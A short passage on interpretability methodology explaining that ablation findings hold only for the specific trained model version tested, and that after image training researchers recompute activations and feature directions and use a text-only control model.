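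An ablation result therefore applies only to the trained version of the model that was tested. After a model is trained on images, researchers have to repeat the test, even if they only care about text and the model's answers look the same. They should recalculate average activations and feature directions from the new version, because the old values may be unnatural for it or may leave part of the information in place. To attribute a change to the images, they also need a copy of the model that had the same additional text training but no images.
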